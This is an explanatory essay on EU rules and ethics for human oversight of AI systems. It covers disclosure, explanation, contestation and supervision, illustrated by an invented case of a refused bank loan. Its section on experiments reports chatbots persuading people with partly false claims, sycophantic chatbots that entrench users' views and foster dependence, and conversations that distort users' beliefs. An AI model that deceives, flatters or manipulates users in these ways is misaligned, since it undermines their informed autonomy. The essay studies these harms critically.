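# Human oversight of AI systems as a design requirement: informed autonomy, the right to challenge a system, and the right to choose a human instead

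## Where the requirement comes from and whom it protects

Human oversight of an AI system means that people supervise it while it runs and can understand it, intervene in it, override it or stop it. In ethics guidelines and in law, this is part of a wider requirement that also covers the people affected by the system. They should know when they are dealing with an AI system, be able to understand and dispute what it produces, and in some situations be able to turn to a human instead. The requirement affects design because most of these safeguards are hard to add later. For example, a bank clerk cannot override a score if the software has no function for it, and a customer cannot easily dispute a decision if nobody recorded the reasons for it.

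The European Union has written this requirement down in unusual detail, first as voluntary ethics and then as law.

### The 2019 guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) says that the group's first draft, from December 2018, drew more than 500 comments, and that the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The group called an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. It derived seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first requirement is "human agency and oversight". The other six are technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and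 accountability.

The first requirement has three parts, starting with fundamental rights, the EU's term for the human rights in its treaties and Charter. Where a system could damage those rights, the group asked organisations to assess the risk before developing the system, consider whether they can reduce or justify that risk, and give outsiders a way to report problems.

Next, on agency, the group wanted users to make informed and autonomous decisions about AI systems. To do that, users need the knowledge and tools to understand and use a system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, the means to assess it for themselves or challenge it. The group also warned of systems that steer people's behaviour in ways they can hardly detect. It treated the right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions as central to a user's autonomy.

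The last part is oversight, which should keep a system from undermining human autonomy or doing other harm. The group named three arrangements. A human in the loop takes part in every decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system. The guidelines also require more testing for systems with less oversight.

### The assessment list and the critics

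Principles of this kind give a designer little practical guidance. The expert group therefore attached a list of questions to the guidelines, had organisations try it out in the second half of 2019, and published the revised version as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The list is meant for a team of designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and front-line staff to work through after a separate assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights.

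The list's questions on agency cover whether people could mistake the system for a human, or fail to notice that advice or a decision came from an algorithm. They also cover what the organisation has done to stop people from relying on the system too much, and whether the system could create attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate behaviour. On oversight, the team must state whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or in command. It must also say whether those humans have had specific training, whether anyone would detect harmful effects, and whether a "stop button" or another procedure can safely abort an operation. None of the questions under this first requirement covers whether a person can challenge a result. The guidelines place redress under accountability, the seventh requirement, so a team that worked only on "human agency and oversight" could overlook it.

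The list is a self-assessment tool. The High-Level Expert Group on AI declined to guarantee that a system assessed with it would meet the seven requirements, and no authority checks the answers.

That was the main complaint about the enterprise. *Laying down the law on AI*, written for the digital rights organisation Access Now by Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the expert group, supported the aims of the guidelines but called them only a first step. Hidvegi and Leufer argued that a company can write off a breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights bind in all circumstances, and they wanted the principles turned into enforceable law. They also objected to what they described as a majority of business representatives in the group. *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, by Michele Loi and co-authors, counted 24 of the 52 members from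 business, 17 from universities and 5 from civil society. By that count, business was the largest bloc but not a majority.

Another complaint was vagueness. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat in the group, called the result "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He had wanted red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe would rule out altogether. But he also called it the "best and most substantial document we have on the planet" on the subject, according to *No red lines*, an article on the website of the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. The two verdicts are compatible because the other documents available in 2019 were weak. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had on the whole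 welcomed the practical and concrete guidance.

The text supports the critics' complaint that it is vague. Almost any product can meet a requirement qualified by "where possible" or "to a satisfactory degree". The trial of the assessment list brought similar feedback. The Insight Centre, which hosts the online version, reports in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group responded by shortening the list, separating legal duties from recommendations and using fewer adjectives open to interpretation. The final list still includes a question about whether people are "adequately" aware of an algorithmic decision, and the company is left to judge what is adequate.

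### From guidelines to the AI Act

Some critics of ethics codes feared that companies would use them to persuade legislators that no binding law was necessary. The EU eventually passed one anyway. The Commission published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. Two months later, two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed a law in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The Act's preamble recalls the seven requirements of 2019 as non-binding principles.

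The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, which puts red lines like Metzinger's into law, though not necessarily where Metzinger would have drawn them. Most of the Act's duties apply to the next tier, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses that endanger safety or fundamental rights, including hiring, access to education and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Separate transparency rules in Article 50 cover chatbots and AI-generated content whether or not the system is high-risk. The Act imposes hardly any duties on many other systems, such as spam filters.

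All three parts of the 2019 requirement are recognisable in this structure. Article 27 requires some deployers, including banks that score credit, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Articles 50 and 86, on disclosure and explanation, cover much of what the group called agency. Article 14 covers human oversight.

### A bank, a chatbot and a refused loan

An invented case shows the different roles under these rules. Ana, a freelance translator, wants to borrow 12,000 euros. The chatbot on her bank's website answers her questions and sends her to an application form. A scoring model then uses her income, debts and account history to estimate how likely she is to repay. Her score falls below the bank's threshold. A loan officer sees the score next to a recommendation to refuse and confirms the refusal, and the bank sends Ana a letter. The bank bought the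 chatbot and the scoring model from software companies.

Those companies are the providers. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its work. If the bank had built the scoring model itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

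Ana has two roles. She is a user of the chatbot because she interacts with it. She has no contact with the scoring model, but she is an affected person, meaning someone about whom a system makes or helps make a decision. The Act lists affected persons in the EU among those it applies to, but doesn't define the term. The word "user" is ambiguous because lawyers have often used it to mean the deployer. The Commission's 2021 proposal did so, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) still explains deployers as "users".

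The agency passage of the 2019 guidelines refers to users. Only the loan officer uses the scoring model, so on a literal reading the officer should receive the tools to understand and challenge the score, but Ana, whose loan is at stake, should not. In 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI partly fixed this by asking about "subjects", the people a system affects, as well as end-users.

The 2018 draft had another gap that would have affected Ana. Loi and co-authors pointed out that the draft defined AI as something that acts in the physical or digital world, which seemed to leave out statistical models that only assist a human decision-maker, as the bank's model does. The Act closes this gap by including predictions and recommendations, as well as decisions, in its definition of an AI system.

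Five questions arise from Ana's refusal, and an answer to one of them seldom answers another.

| Question | Main legal rule |
|---|---|
| Did anyone tell her? | AI Act, Article 50: people must learn that they are interacting with an AI system |
| Can she understand the result? | AI Act, Article 86: the deployer must explain the part a listed high-risk system played in certain decisions |
| Can she challenge it? | GDPR, Article 22: a person may contest certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing |
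| Can she have a person instead? | No general right; GDPR, Article 22 gives a right to human intervention in those same decisions |
| Is anyone supervising the system? | AI Act, Article 14: providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |

The GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

If the chatbot introduces itself as an AI, Ana knows what she is chatting with, but not that a different system will score her. If the letter mentions the score, she knows that a model took part, but she may not know why her score was low. The letter might also give the reason, such as an old debt that she has in fact repaid. That explanation helps her only if she can tell someone the debt was repaid, and that person must answer her and have the power to change the decision.

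A person can challenge a system only after the model has done its work, while someone who can choose a human instead may avoid the model altogether. That choice is hard to define. The 2018 draft suggested an opt-out from some kinds of scoring, and Loi and co-authors asked whether this meant judgement by a human who ignores statistical knowledge. If so, they could not see why a traditional table of risks should be treated differently from an AI. They added that someone who opts out of credit scoring may find that no one will lend to them.

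The bank may watch its scoring model closely, and find and fix a fault, without ever telling Ana. It may also give her full information and a complaints form while its loan officer confirms every recommendation without reading it. The officer works for the bank, so oversight protects Ana only as far as the bank's instructions and the officer's attention allow.

### When the rules apply

Ana cannot yet rely on all of this. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of them. The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video had until 2 December 2026 to mark that output if their systems were already on the market by then. The requirements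 for the high-risk uses in Annex III were also due on 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems in products apply from 2 August 2028.

Credit scoring belongs to the Annex III group, as Leaseurope, the federation of European leasing companies, notes. In December 2026, the oversight rules for the model that scored Ana are therefore still a year away, and they will apply more than eight and a half years after the guidelines appeared. The company that supplies the bank's chatbot, however, must already design it so that she learns she is dealing with an AI. Her rights under the GDPR do not depend on this timetable, though lawyers can argue over whether Article 22 still covers her refusal after the officer confirmed it.

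In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justified the delay because technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and companies would otherwise have faced much higher costs. Someone refused a loan in the meantime has less protection, since it arrives sixteen months later than promised, although the legislators maintained that the level of protection stays the same. They also softened the Act's rule on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures that support such understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual, such as a loan officer, reaches a particular level.

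The new rules may not help Ana even after December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Under the regulation's preamble, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, so a provider could go on selling an old scoring model to new banks. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such final date. Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change, since lenders retrain their models on fresh data. In their comments on the 2018 draft, Loi and co-authors asked, with trust in mind, whether retraining is enough to make an AI a different system. For a bank with an old model, whether Article 14 applies now depends on the answer.

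## What it means for a person to decide with informed autonomy

The safeguards Ana is waiting for serve, at least partly, respect for human autonomy, the first of the four principles in the 2019 guidelines. Autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own life. Some philosophers explain it in terms of a person's desires, others in terms of their circumstances. Both accounts matter here because a bank can interfere with a person's desires or their circumstances.

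### Desires, options and independence

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want to be rid of the craving. If the addict then takes the drug, they act on a desire they reject, and Frankfurt held that their will is not free. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea into a theory of autonomy. Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher values.

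A skilful manipulator could make people endorse whatever the manipulator wanted, and their choices would still pass this test. Dworkin therefore also required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted the person's reflection, for instance by deceiving or manipulating them. If Ana has thought about the debt and stands by her wish to take it on, the wish is her own, though less clearly so if she stands by it only because her bank has hidden what the loan will cost.

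Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, argued that autonomy depends partly on a person's circumstances. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) sets three conditions for an autonomous life: the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. To show why options matter, Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food to survive, but he can choose only such things as when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear. He may endorse every desire he acts on and still have no real control over his life. On Raz's account, Ana's autonomy depends partly on the credit market, including whether any other lender will consider her.

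*The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning*, by Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, proposes that an autonomous person is well-informed and able to make free decisions. To be well-informed, a person needs enough relevant and neutral information to understand the consequences. To decide freely, they need a chance to speak and to act accordingly.

A person has informed autonomy when they decide for their own reasons, know what they are dealing with and have real alternatives. It comes in degrees. For example, hardly anyone reads every clause of a loan contract.

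### Five ways to undermine it

Deception gives a person false beliefs. Suppose Ana reads in the bank's chat window that she must buy insurance to get the loan, when the insurance is optional. Her reasoning may be faultless, but it starts from a false belief.

Manipulation can work without false statements. "Online Manipulation" (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in the way someone makes decisions. Suppose the bank's software infers from Ana's account that she runs short of money at the end of the month and accepts expensive credit more readily late at night. The bank then shows her a credit offer late at night at the end of the month. The offer may be accurate, but Ana does not know why she is seeing it at that moment.

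If every lender Ana can use relies on a scoring model and offers no alternative, she must accept scoring or go without credit. Coercion normally involves a threat, and nobody threatens her, so it may be more exact to say, in Raz's terms, that she lacks adequate options. Whether or not this is coercion, her ticking the box to accept scoring is weak evidence of what she wants.

A system's output can also replace thinking that a person would otherwise have done. Ana might ask the chatbot how much debt she can live with and copy the figure into her application without considering how much risk she is willing to bear. In professionals, such as a loan officer who confirms scores without reading them, this problem is known as automation bias.

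Dependence takes longer to develop. After a year of consulting the chatbot before every large purchase, Ana may no longer trust herself to plan a budget. If the bank then changes the chatbot to promote its own products, she will find it hard to stop using it.

The refusal of Ana's loan does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The bank was deciding about its own money, and her autonomy gives her no claim to it. But the refusal narrows her options, and if it rests on a debt she has already repaid, she has to plan around an error she may be unable to see. Autonomy therefore supports a claim to learn of the error and have it corrected, but not to a particular result. Fairness and accuracy are probably stronger grounds than autonomy for protecting people scored by the model, and some philosophers add dignity.

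### From autonomy to design

The argument that connects autonomy with the design of AI systems has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People have a claim to decide by their own reasons in matters that concern their own lives.
2. AI systems can defeat this claim by deception, manipulation, the lack of an exit, displaced judgment or dependence.
3. Disclosure, explanation, contestation, a human alternative and supervision each counter some of these threats.
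4. Providers and deployers should therefore build systems with these features.

Most people would accept that a person has a right to decide by their own reasons, but that right has limits. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues start from the position that no right is absolute and that each must be balanced against others. Lenders have a legitimate interest in choosing their borrowers, and the law sometimes protects borrowers from loans they want but cannot afford. Even with these limits, anyone who interferes with another person's decision owes a justification, and increasing sales is a poor justification.

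The three premises also do not establish the conclusion on their own, because a feature may counter a threat and still be too burdensome or work less well than a simple ban. This depends on how serious the threats are, which is partly an empirical question.

### What the experiments measured

The largest experiments concern political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after the chat. The researchers instructed the treatment group's models to argue for a set position, then compared this group's final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

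The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by nearly 12 percentage points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about each individual added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average, although many people fear this kind of targeting. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.60 points, from 8.34 with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

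These results support the premise about deception better than the premise about manipulation. Giving someone evidence is normally a respectful way to change their mind, but nobody can check 25 claims during a short chat, and some of the claims were false. The small effect of personal information is only partly reassuring, because the researchers gave the models participants' opinions and, in some conditions, nine demographic and political details, while Ana's bank has years of her transactions.

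A shift on a rating scale might not lead to action, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could sign a petition after the conversation. The researchers counted only people who completed every step of signing and still found sizable effects.

Flattery works differently because the user has usually already formed an opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with a live chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot was sycophantic and took their side. These participants became surer that they were right, by 1.06 points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points. But they rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.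 The differences remained after the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI.

The study measured intentions, so it does not show how many friendships suffered. It does suggest that users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a product is harmless. The participants would probably have endorsed their new certainty if asked, which is why Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence matters.

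In all three of these studies, the researchers arranged the influence they measured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often something similar happens in ordinary use, applying an automated, privacy-protecting tool to 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values.

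The most common severe problem was that a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality. This occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Some later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

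Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what users do afterwards. The figures come from the company's own product and cannot be applied to a bank's chatbot. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Severe cases are rare per conversation, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so many are still affected.

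### Choosing to delegate

Someone who lets a machine decide has not necessarily given up autonomy. Dworkin argued that a person who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not, for that reason alone, less autonomous. Likewise, a person may have excellent reasons to let software pay her bills. If autonomy required her to do everything herself, she would also lose it by hiring an accountant.

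Sharma and colleagues accept this point and distinguish deference from disempowerment. In their example, someone has lost the ability to navigate by the stars because they use GPS, but they still know where they are and choose where to go. Delegation becomes a problem when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not reflect their values.

Value judgments are therefore harder to hand over than calculations. Ana can let the chatbot calculate her monthly payment. But whether a larger flat is worth ten years of debt depends on what she cares about, and a general-purpose answer may substitute someone else's priorities for hers. She could still reasonably ask for advice on that.

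The argument for safeguards still holds despite this objection, but their purpose changes. They should help Ana delegate knowingly, notice when the arrangement goes wrong and take the decision back. A rule that forced her to make every decision herself would override her choice to delegate.

### What each safeguard can counter

| Threat | Safeguards that help | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
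| Deception | Disclosure, explanation | Ana may not recognise a false claim about the product |
| Manipulation | Supervision | The supervisor works for the company that profits |
| No exit | A human alternative | Other lenders may still refuse her |
| Displaced judgment | Explanation, contestation | She may accept the output without using either |
| Dependence | A human alternative, supervision | Harm may appear only after months of use |

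No safeguard covers every row, and manipulation is the least well covered. Because the influence is hidden, Ana has no reason to ask for an explanation or to complain. Telling her that she is chatting with an AI corrects one false belief, but she still learns nothing about the timing of an offer. Whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade has to be tested separately.

Informed autonomy therefore depends heavily on supervision. As Subías-Beltrán and colleagues read the 2019 guidelines, the expert group presented human supervision as the way to leave people a meaningful opportunity for choice. Supervision does this only indirectly. A supervisor at the bank can notice that late-night offers lead to unusually many defaults and stop the offers, but this doesn't give Ana a choice she can make herself.

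Someone must watch a system over time because users can become dependent on it gradually. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion that remembers a child's loneliness, tells the child it missed them and invites them to come back. No single message looks harmful, but over weeks the child may come to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

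A simple technical limit can create risks of its own. The proposal would generally stop these systems from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations. Roeingh points out that a system without memory could miss that a child had disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before, and the proposal makes an exception for safety. These rules would protect minors, so they would not apply to Ana, who is an adult.

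### Where influence becomes manipulation

A sceptic can object that all design influences choice. Any loan form must list the repayment periods in some order, and any default will attract some borrowers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that neutral design is often impossible.

They are right, but some influences are still worse than others. One useful test is whether the person would still accept the influence after having it explained. If the bank preselects three years and shows the total cost beside each alternative, Ana can learn why and still be content with the default. She would probably resent the late-night offer if she knew how the bank had timed it.

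Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition would not cover a pop-up that returns after each refusal, because the pop-up hides nothing and works by wearing people down. Regulators, however, commonly treat such nagging as a "dark pattern", the usual name for interface designs that trick or pressure people.

In the AI Act, the legislators drew the line much further out. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

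- It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

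Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority does not have to prove that the company wanted to cause harm, and harm to financial interests can count. But meeting all the conditions at once is hard. If a late-night offer persuades Ana to borrow 500 euros more than she had planned, the harm may well be too small. She also cannot show what she would have done without the offer.

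The bank may be able to show it for its customers as a group. Companies often test designs by showing two versions to random groups of customers, which is also how Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion. Since the article covers groups as well as individuals, the bank's own test results could become evidence against it, if an authority knows to ask for them. The conditions also fit poorly with slow harms. Roeingh notes that the drafters did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind.

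### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, has a lower threshold. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on digital design. It covers dealings between businesses and consumers, with or without AI. It would therefore not cover political persuasion of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues tested, unless someone used that persuasion to sell something.

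Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in other ways. The ban would not require significant harm or proof that a particular customer changed their mind. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, whereas this one would apply to every trader with an online interface. Ana's bank would be among them.

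The proposal would also blacklist ten practices as unfair in all circumstances. These include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission could extend this list without a new law. It could also impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU.

The proposal is weaker on the use of personal data. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses specially protected data, such as health data. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, objects that advertisers could still sort adults by whether they are rich or poor. The bank could still target Ana with a loan advertisement because she is short of money,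 although she could argue that the way it presents the offer breaks Article 10. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it.

Much would depend on who counts as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, just as age or disability can. But under the draft, the circumstances must be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A freelance translator at the end of a bad month may not qualify as vulnerable, even if the bank's data show that she is easier to sell to at such times.

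### Who does the work

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the civil liberties network European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal's individual rights and settings leave much of the work of protection to the person who needs it. Article 17 recognises that endless scrolling, autoplay and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

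Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tedious and then blamed the law. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features. People who answer consultations are not a random sample of the public, but the fact that many users never change a default setting supports the criticism. Someone who already uses a service compulsively would also find it hard to switch off the feature that keeps them there.

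The criticism counts against safeguards that work only when people use them, but much less against bans, protective defaults and supervision, which help Ana even if she never opens a settings menu. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to business models that profit from engagement and to companies' advantage in power and information. If this is right, giving Ana more information will not remove the incentive, and the premise about what safeguards can counter holds only if companies carry much of the burden. Individual rights are still useful, because no default setting can account for the fact that she has repaid a particular debt.

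The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply only twelve months after it enters into force. Until then, the 2005 directive protects Ana from misleading and aggressive sales practices. But if a design is not on that directive's blacklist, an authority or a court must establish case by case that it is unfair.

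## Being told that one is dealing with an AI

The AI Act's disclosure rules already apply to chatbots, and companies can comply cheaply, since a single sentence on a screen is often enough. Different companies owe Ana two such disclosures under different articles, one about the chatbot she talks to and one about the scoring model she never sees.

### The chatbot notice and the scoring notice

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires a chatbot's provider to design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. Under Article 26(11), if a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a scoring model, makes decisions about people or helps to make them, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. The Act's preamble adds that the deployer should state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation.

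The chatbot notice helps Ana judge how far to trust the answers she gets. Without the scoring notice, she would not know the scoring system existed. A refusal letter signed by a loan officer suggests that a person considered her application, and nothing else in her dealings with the bank would correct that impression.

The chatbot notice is already compulsory, even for chatbots that were on the market long before August 2026. The scoring notice is one of the postponed duties for high-risk systems, so the bank does not yet have to give it to Ana, and may never have to if it keeps its old model.

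### Which systems must disclose themselves

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the article, so companies have good reason to follow them.

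Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) applies to a system that meets four conditions:

- **It is an AI system.** An out-of-office email or a quick reply that follows fixed rules is not.
- **Its provider intends it to interact with people.** Each side must be able to respond to the other. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may speak first. A spam filter does not interact in this sense, and neither does a gate that recognises faces.
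- **The interaction is direct.** If an adviser uses an AI tool while helping a customer, the customer is dealing with the adviser.
- **It interacts with natural persons**, the legal term for human beings. Exchanges between two computer systems do not count if their output is not meant to reach anyone.

The bank's chatbot meets all four, but the scoring model does not, because Ana cannot exchange anything with it. The Commission expressly excludes decision-support systems that work in the background and only show their user a result. Without Article 26(11), then, Ana would never hear about the scoring model, even though it affects her life more than the chatbot does.

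### When and how

Article 50(5) requires clear and distinguishable information no later than the first interaction. For a chatbot, the Commission takes this to mean informing people at least once at the start of each session, and again for each new person. The provider can choose the technique, such as a banner, a greeting or a spoken sentence at the start of a call, provided that people, including those with disabilities, notice and understand it. If children are likely to use the system, they must be able to understand the notice too.

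Under the guidelines, several kinds of notice are insufficient. A company cannot rely only on its terms and conditions, since people often do not read them. A watermark that only software can detect does not inform the person in the conversation. The word "assistant" is too ambiguous because humans can also be assistants. "Services on this website use AI" is too general, and "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) does not make clear that no person is answering. In a phone call, a distinctive tone may support the spoken notice but cannot replace it.

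One prominent notice is enough in most cases, but the Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" where the risk is greater. Its examples include systems that interact with children or elderly people, AI companions, conversations with users in distress, and settings where people are more easily misled, such as financial advice and complaints handling. A bank chatbot that gives opening hours may therefore need one notice, while one that discusses how much a customer can afford to borrow may need several. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message that appears everywhere. The system must always disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this.

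A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Ana could complain to the national market surveillance authority without proving that the missing notice harmed her.

### The exception for obvious cases

A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The standard comes from EU consumer law, where courts use it to describe the average consumer. The provider first has to establish who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target group, and then consider whether an average member of that audience would notice that it is an AI.

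The Commission reads this exception narrowly, so few consumer products will qualify. There must be "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction, and general awareness that chatbots exist does not prove that people recognise one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, provided the AI is obvious to every likely player, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but not a police chatbot through which the public reports offences.

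This strictness puts little burden on companies, since an unnecessary notice takes up one line of a screen. It protects the minority who would otherwise not realise they are dealing with an AI, and authorities do not have to argue about how observant the average customer is.

### AI agents and the people behind them

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and may contact people its user has never met, for instance to book a table, answer letters or negotiate a price. The Commission wants agents designed to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider that cannot predict whom an agent will contact should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

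Article 50(1) requires disclosure only of the fact that the system is an AI. The Commission added the requirement to name the person behind it, citing the need to trace who delegated the task and who answers for the consequences. A court might not accept this addition, but it sensibly reflects what the other side needs. A seller who knows that software is negotiating, but not for whom, cannot tell who will be bound by the deal.

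### Hard cases

Ana writes to the bank, and software drafts the reply. If a clerk reads the draft properly and sends it, she is corresponding with a person and nobody has to mention the AI. If the clerk sends it unread, the exemption should not apply, since the Commission does not accept that the mere possibility of human review removes the duty to disclose. But that duty falls on the software's provider, which cannot see whether the clerk has read the draft. The provider could make the program add a notice to every draft sent within a few seconds, though a clerk can also wait without reading. The guidelines also do not explain what a proper review of a letter involves. For published texts on matters of public interest, which come under a separate rule, the Commission does not accept a superficial grammar check as review, and an authority might apply the same standard to letters.

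The Commission gives a robotic companion that closely resembles a real animal as an example of a system where people must be told they are dealing with an AI. The buyer already knows this, but the provider also has to consider people who have not seen the box, such as a grandchild or a care home resident who strokes the pet. The exception for obvious cases would be more plausible if the pet had visible mechanical parts. A suitable notice for a pet is harder to design than a banner, and a spoken one would reduce the realism people buy it for.

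When Ana's AI agent phones a restaurant, it should begin by telling the waiter that it is an AI calling for her. The case for disclosure is stronger here than with a chatbot that Ana opened herself, because the waiter did not choose to talk to software. If the restaurant's own AI system answers, the call is between two machines and Article 50(1) may not apply. The agent often cannot detect this in advance, so the safest design is to disclose every time.

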